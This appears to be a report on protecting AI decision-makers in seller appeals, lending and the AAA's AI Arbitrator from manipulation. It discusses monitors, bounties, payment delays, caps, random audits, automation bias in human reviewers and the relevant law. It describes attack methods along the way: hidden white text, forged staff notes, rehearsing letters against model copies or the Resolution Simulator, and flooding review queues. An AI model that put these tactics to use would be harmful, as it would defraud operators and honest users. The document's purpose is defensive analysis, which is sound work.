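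Most alarms will be false if searches are rare. If one appeal in 1,000 is part of a search, and the monitor catches 90% of those while flagging 1% of honest appeals, only about 8% of its alarms will be correct. A seller who has lost her income may well write three similar letters in a week, so an alarm should lead to a closer look rather than an automatic refusal. Monitoring also misses anyone who practises on a purchased copy of the model and submits only the finished letter.

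A bounty pays outsiders to find such letters first. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with more than 500 participants, who together broke every scenario in a selected set, while the automated search broke 69%. In June 2026 Anthropic reported on a one-week bounty run with Gray Swan, in which experts attacked several models in 11 scenarios without knowing which model they faced. Each person could submit only one successful attack per scenario and model, which rewarded finding new weaknesses over repeating one trick. Between 0.19% and 14.29% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model.

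The marketplace could run its bounty on a copy of the system with invented sellers, so nobody has to file a false appeal. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human testers the details of every defence. The prize need not match what a fraud ring could earn, because it can attract skilled people who would never commit fraud. But if nobody claims a small prize, perhaps nobody tried very hard, so the marketplace should publish the number of attempts with the result.

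## Human review, appeals and legal duties

Some attacks will get past even a well-tested AI enforcer, so the operator needs ways to catch and undo wrong decisions. Human reviewers can do some of this, and so can simpler measures such as a delay before payment.

### Evidence, delays, caps and reversal

A reviewer needs to see the same input as the AI enforcer. A person would miss white text on a white page, so the marketplace should show reviewers each appeal's original page beside the text its software extracted, and highlight any differences.

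A delay gives other evidence time to arrive. The dishonest loan applicant from earlier expects to make $450 from an attack that costs $50, works 30% of the time and carries a 10% risk of a $10,000 penalty. Suppose the lender now waits three days before paying, and replies from employers expose a fifth of the false applications it had approved. Her chance of success falls to 24% and her chance of getting caught rises to 16%, so the attack is worth

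0.24 × 5,000 − 50 − 0.16 × 10,000 = −$450.

Honest borrowers have to wait three days too, which may be a long time for someone whose car has broken down.

Another option is to let the model approve loans only up to $3,000 and have a person decide larger ones. With this cap and no delay, the applicant's attack loses $150 on average. But a fraud ring using false names faces no penalty, so it would still make $850 per attempt, and only a cap below about $167 would stop it. The ring could also take out many small loans, but a daily limit on total automated lending would restrict the losses. With a limit of $200,000 a day, a new trick that takes the lender a week to notice can cost at most $1.4 million.

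The harder a decision is to reverse, the stronger the case for a delay or a low cap. The marketplace can close the seller's account again if it discovers that her letter contained a forged staff note, but a lender may never recover money from a borrower who has disappeared.

### Approvals that nobody appeals

Operators learn about only one kind of error from appeals, because people appeal decisions that go against them, and someone who got a loan by manipulating the model has every reason to keep quiet. Suppose a lender's model wrongly refuses 50 people and wrongly approves 50, and half of those wrongly refused appeal. The lender learns of 25 wrongful refusals and no wrongful approvals. It might then make the model more lenient, which would help attackers.

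Random audits can find the other errors. If 1% of approvals are manipulated, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one, though it will contain only three on average. Finding one can warn the lender of the problem, but the audit leaves most of the bad loans in place. The auditor also has to check facts outside the file, because a well-made false application looks fine on its own.

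Deterring applicants takes more audits. For the applicant above, the attack is no longer profitable once her chance of getting caught rises from 10% to 14.5%. Audits of approved loans affect only the 30% of attempts that succeed, so the lender would have to audit 15% of approvals, assuming that every audit of a false application exposes it. The lender could audit fewer if it also recovered the money.

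A lender will also want to audit applications that look suspicious, since these audits should find more fraud per hour of work. It should keep their results separate from those of its random audits, because only the random sample gives an unbiased estimate of how common manipulation is. Attackers can also learn to avoid whatever triggers a targeted audit.

An opposing party can do some of this checking for free. In the Ibirité court case, the bank's lawyers found the hidden instruction. A lender could imitate this by assigning an employee to argue against a sample of large approvals. The marketplace could ask buyers whose orders arrived late to comment before it reopens an account, although a rival could abuse this by posing as a buyer.

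### The AI Arbitrator

Arbitration already has an opposing party. The AI Arbitrator opened for construction disputes on 3 November 2025, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). It now also takes commercial disputes. All cases must have two parties and rely on documents alone. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) and its American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page describe the process:

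1. **Consent.** The claimant files online and pays $2,500. The other party has ten business days to agree, and if it refuses, the claimant gets the fee back.
2. **Documents.** Each side submits its arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The AI and the human arbitrator may consider nothing else.
3. **Party checks.** The AI summarises the submissions, and the parties correct or comment on the summaries.
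4. **Analysis.** The AI identifies and analyses the key issues, and the human arbitrator reviews its work.
5. **Draft award.** The AI drafts a decision with brief reasons. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of it.
6. **Signature.** The arbitrator signs the award, which is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments.

The third step is a good defence against a hidden instruction that distorts a summary, because the other side has a strong reason to notice. But the parties never see the AI's analysis of the key issues or its draft award. If an instruction affected only those later stages, the human arbitrator would have to catch it without the parties' help.

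The check by the parties also disappears when one of them stops taking part. Once both have agreed to the process, a case can continue even if the respondent submits nothing. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* (2026) update from January says the platform flags such gaps for the arbitrator. This is a useful alert that the claimant's evidence is unanswered, but it doesn't show whether the evidence is genuine.

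Parties can also test their arguments before filing them. In March 2026 the American Arbitration Association (2026) launched the Resolution Simulator, which gives one party a simulated decision in a construction dispute, using the same reasoning and analysis as the AI Arbitrator. It is meant to help parties plan strategy or decide whether to settle. A party could also use it to try several versions of an argument against an opposing case it wrote itself, then file the version that did best. That version could still fail, because the real opponent may argue differently.

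After the arbitrator signs the award, the rules allow corrections only to clerical, typographical and calculation errors. A US court can set aside an award obtained by fraud, but the losing party generally must ask within three months and may not discover hidden text by then. Parties can reduce this risk by agreeing at the start that the award will be advisory.

There is little evidence yet on how well the process works. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), a law firm's report, says that the tool had not issued an award by March 2026, partly because both parties must agree to use it. The American Arbitration Association says that "early results" show savings of 20–25% in time and at least 35% in cost. But in December, Law360's *The AI Arbitrator* (2025) described almost identical figures as expectations, so they probably began as forecasts. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators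 Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reports another figure from the association, a cut from 60–75 days to 30–45, which would be a time saving of 40–50%.

### How often reviewers correct wrong advice

The human signature is a weak safeguard if arbitrators simply approve what the AI drafts. Gorer (2026) warns in *AI Arbitration* that they could become reviewers of its output instead of independent decision-makers. *The AI Arbitrator*, an opinion piece on the American Arbitration Association's website, argues that arbitrators will be extra vigilant because they know they are part of an important experiment. That may be true of the first few cases, but vigilance is harder to maintain after a long run of correct drafts.

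Experiments in medicine give reason to worry. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
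|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists had the original images, so giving reviewers the original document isn't enough by itself. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. Arbitrators have more time per case than radiologists and can read the other side's objections, so they may do better. But wrong suggestions came up often in the experiment, and a reviewer who sees one manipulated case in a thousand has less reason to stay alert.

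The order in which a reviewer sees things also matters. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs that made people think before accepting an AI's advice, for example by having them decide before seeing it. People followed wrong advice less often with these designs than when the advice simply came with an explanation, though they liked the designs less. With the AI Arbitrator, the human arbitrator reads the AI's analysis before settling on an outcome. Asking the arbitrator to write down a provisional outcome first would take longer and reduce the promised savings.

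Review can also make good decisions worse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined results from 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Combinations tended to help when the people alone were better than the AI. A lender should therefore give reviewers tasks where they have an advantage, such as phoning an employer, rather than ask them to estimate default risk from the same data as the model.

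An operator can test its reviewers the same way it tests an automated grader, by mixing in cases with known errors. Counting how often reviewers change the AI's decisions is less useful, because a reviewer who changes 2% of them may be careless or may be reviewing very good decisions. The share of known errors the reviewer catches helps show which is true. Reviewers should know that there are test cases but not which ones they are, and the operator has to remove these cases before anyone acts on the results.

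### Arguments aimed at the reviewer

A seller's letter can persuade both models and humans. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI out-persuaded champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Deciding whether to donate is different from checking a file against a rule, so the result doesn't show how often a trained reviewer would be persuaded. But it does make it unsafe to assume that reviewers will reject an argument that fooled the model.

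Suppose an argument has a 35% chance of swaying the model and a 50% chance of swaying a reviewer. If the two chances are independent, it sways both 17.5% of the time. If the arguments that sway the model also sway people, it could sway both 35% of the time, and the review would add no protection.

The marketplace can reduce this overlap by splitting the review. One person checks the order records and the courier's data without reading the letter, and a second reads the letter with those findings at hand. An attacker can't practise on the reviewers as easily as on a model, since people are slow and remember letters they have seen. The attacker could instead practise on a language model told to act as a reviewer, though it is unclear how well that would carry over to real people.

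### Sending only some cases to people

Having a person sign off on every decision is expensive, so many systems let AI decide first and send only some cases to a human. Kota's proposal for prediction markets sends people the questions on which three models disagree or lack confidence. UMA sends disputed outcomes to its token holders, and Gensyn would let a large enough majority in a human vote overturn an AI's answer.

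The table compares these approaches for a lender with 10,000 approvals, of which 100 are manipulated. It assumes reviewers correct 45% of the manipulated cases they read, about the rate for the most experienced radiologists. The second row uses the results of sending Jev's low-confidence answers to a person, which escalated 26% of correct decisions and cut the adaptive attack's successes by 38%.

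| Cases that people read | Number read | Manipulated cases among them | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 100 | 45 |
| Those with low confidence | About 2,600 | 38 | 17 |
| Those the borrower disputes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A random 5% | 500 | 5 | About 2 |

Reviewing every file corrects the most cases but costs nearly four times as much as reviewing only the low-confidence ones. The difference in corrections may be smaller than it looks, because a reviewer with fewer files can spend longer on each and make more phone calls. Reviewing a random 5% corrects very few cases, but it is the only one of the cheaper options that would let the lender estimate how much manipulation it is missing.

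Waiting for someone to dispute a decision doesn't catch wrongly approved loans, because the borrower is happy with the result. It works much better for bets, where every wrong payout costs somebody money. The person who lost money still needs time to object and a judge who has no stake in the outcome.

Whichever approach an operator chooses, it should decide in advance what happens when reviewers have too much work. An attacker could flood the queue with weak appeals so that reviewers hurry through the strong one. If unreviewed cases are approved automatically after a deadline, the attacker can succeed just by flooding the queue. Leaving the original decision in place is safer for the operator, but it makes honest people wait.

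### What laws and official guidance require

Lawmakers have begun to address attacks on AI systems, mostly in general terms.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | What it asks for | What it leaves undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law, but not yet in application for credit scoring | An appropriate level of robustness, and measures against adversarial examples and poisoned training data | What level is appropriate and how to measure it |
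| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 22 | Law | A way to get human intervention in many fully automated decisions | How well the system or the reviewer must resist manipulation |
| Brazil's Resolution 615 of 2025 | Binding on most courts | Human supervision, security measures, and audits of high-risk tools | Which attacks a tool must withstand |
| US guidance on bank models | Guidance | Validation, monitoring and independent challenge | Whether validation must include attacks |
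| NIST's attack taxonomy | Voluntary | Common terms for attacks and defences | Any pass mark |

Article 15 is the most specific about attacks. It applies to systems that the Act calls high-risk, including those that assess individuals' creditworthiness and those that help judges apply the law or do similar work in arbitration. A European version of the AI Arbitrator would therefore probably be covered. Systems for detecting financial fraud are exempt from the credit category, although criminals have reason to attack them. The marketplace's appeals model is probably also outside the high-risk list.

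These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for credit-scoring systems and others on the same list, largely because the technical standards weren't ready. A lender whose system is already in use by then will generally have to comply only if it later changes the system's design significantly.

Article 15 is also unclear about who counts as an attacker. It requires resilience against attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system's outputs. A loan applicant is authorised to submit data, but presumably not to manipulate the result. The article then lists inputs designed to make a model err, which suggests that it covers an applicant's adversarial example, but a court may have to settle the point.

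The Act's article on human oversight requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the output. It doesn't set a minimum share of errors that these people must catch.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. An operator relying on the contract or consent exception must still let the person get human intervention, state their case and contest the decision. European data protection authorities say that the human involved must have the authority and competence to change the result, so a routine signature isn't enough. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a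 credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

The article protects people from automated decisions but does little to help operators stop manipulation. For example, only the borrower has the right to contest a manipulated loan approval, and the borrower benefited from it. The article protects only individuals, so a company that sells on the marketplace can't use it. The EU's Digital Services Act forbids larger platforms from deciding complaints about content moderation solely by automated means, but closing an account for late shipping may not count as content moderation.

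In Brazil, the council that oversees the courts issued Resolution 615 in March 2025. It bars judges from using generative AI as an autonomous decision-maker and leaves them fully responsible for any ruling the AI helps to write, but it lets each judge choose whether to mention the AI in the ruling. The council's later technical note, described above, covers hidden instructions.

In April 2026, US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on models. The new version is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and excludes generative AI. It therefore covers a loan scorer at a large bank but not a language-model judge, even though the judge can be attacked in more ways. A bank that validates its scorer only on past loans could claim it followed the guidance, but an examiner could reply that validation should also cover foreseeable misuse.

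*LaPaglia v. Valve* was the first court case about whether an arbitrator who uses AI to help draft an award has outsourced the job, Bloomberg Government reports. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* describes a Canadian decision that set aside an award because the arbitrator had relied too much on AI, and asks how anyone could detect such reliance if the award contained no glaring errors. A record of the arbitrator's provisional view, the AI's draft and every edit would help to show how much the arbitrator relied on AI. Parties who use the AI Arbitrator see only the final award, so they would have to get such a record from the association, whose rules let it withhold documents it considers privileged or confidential.
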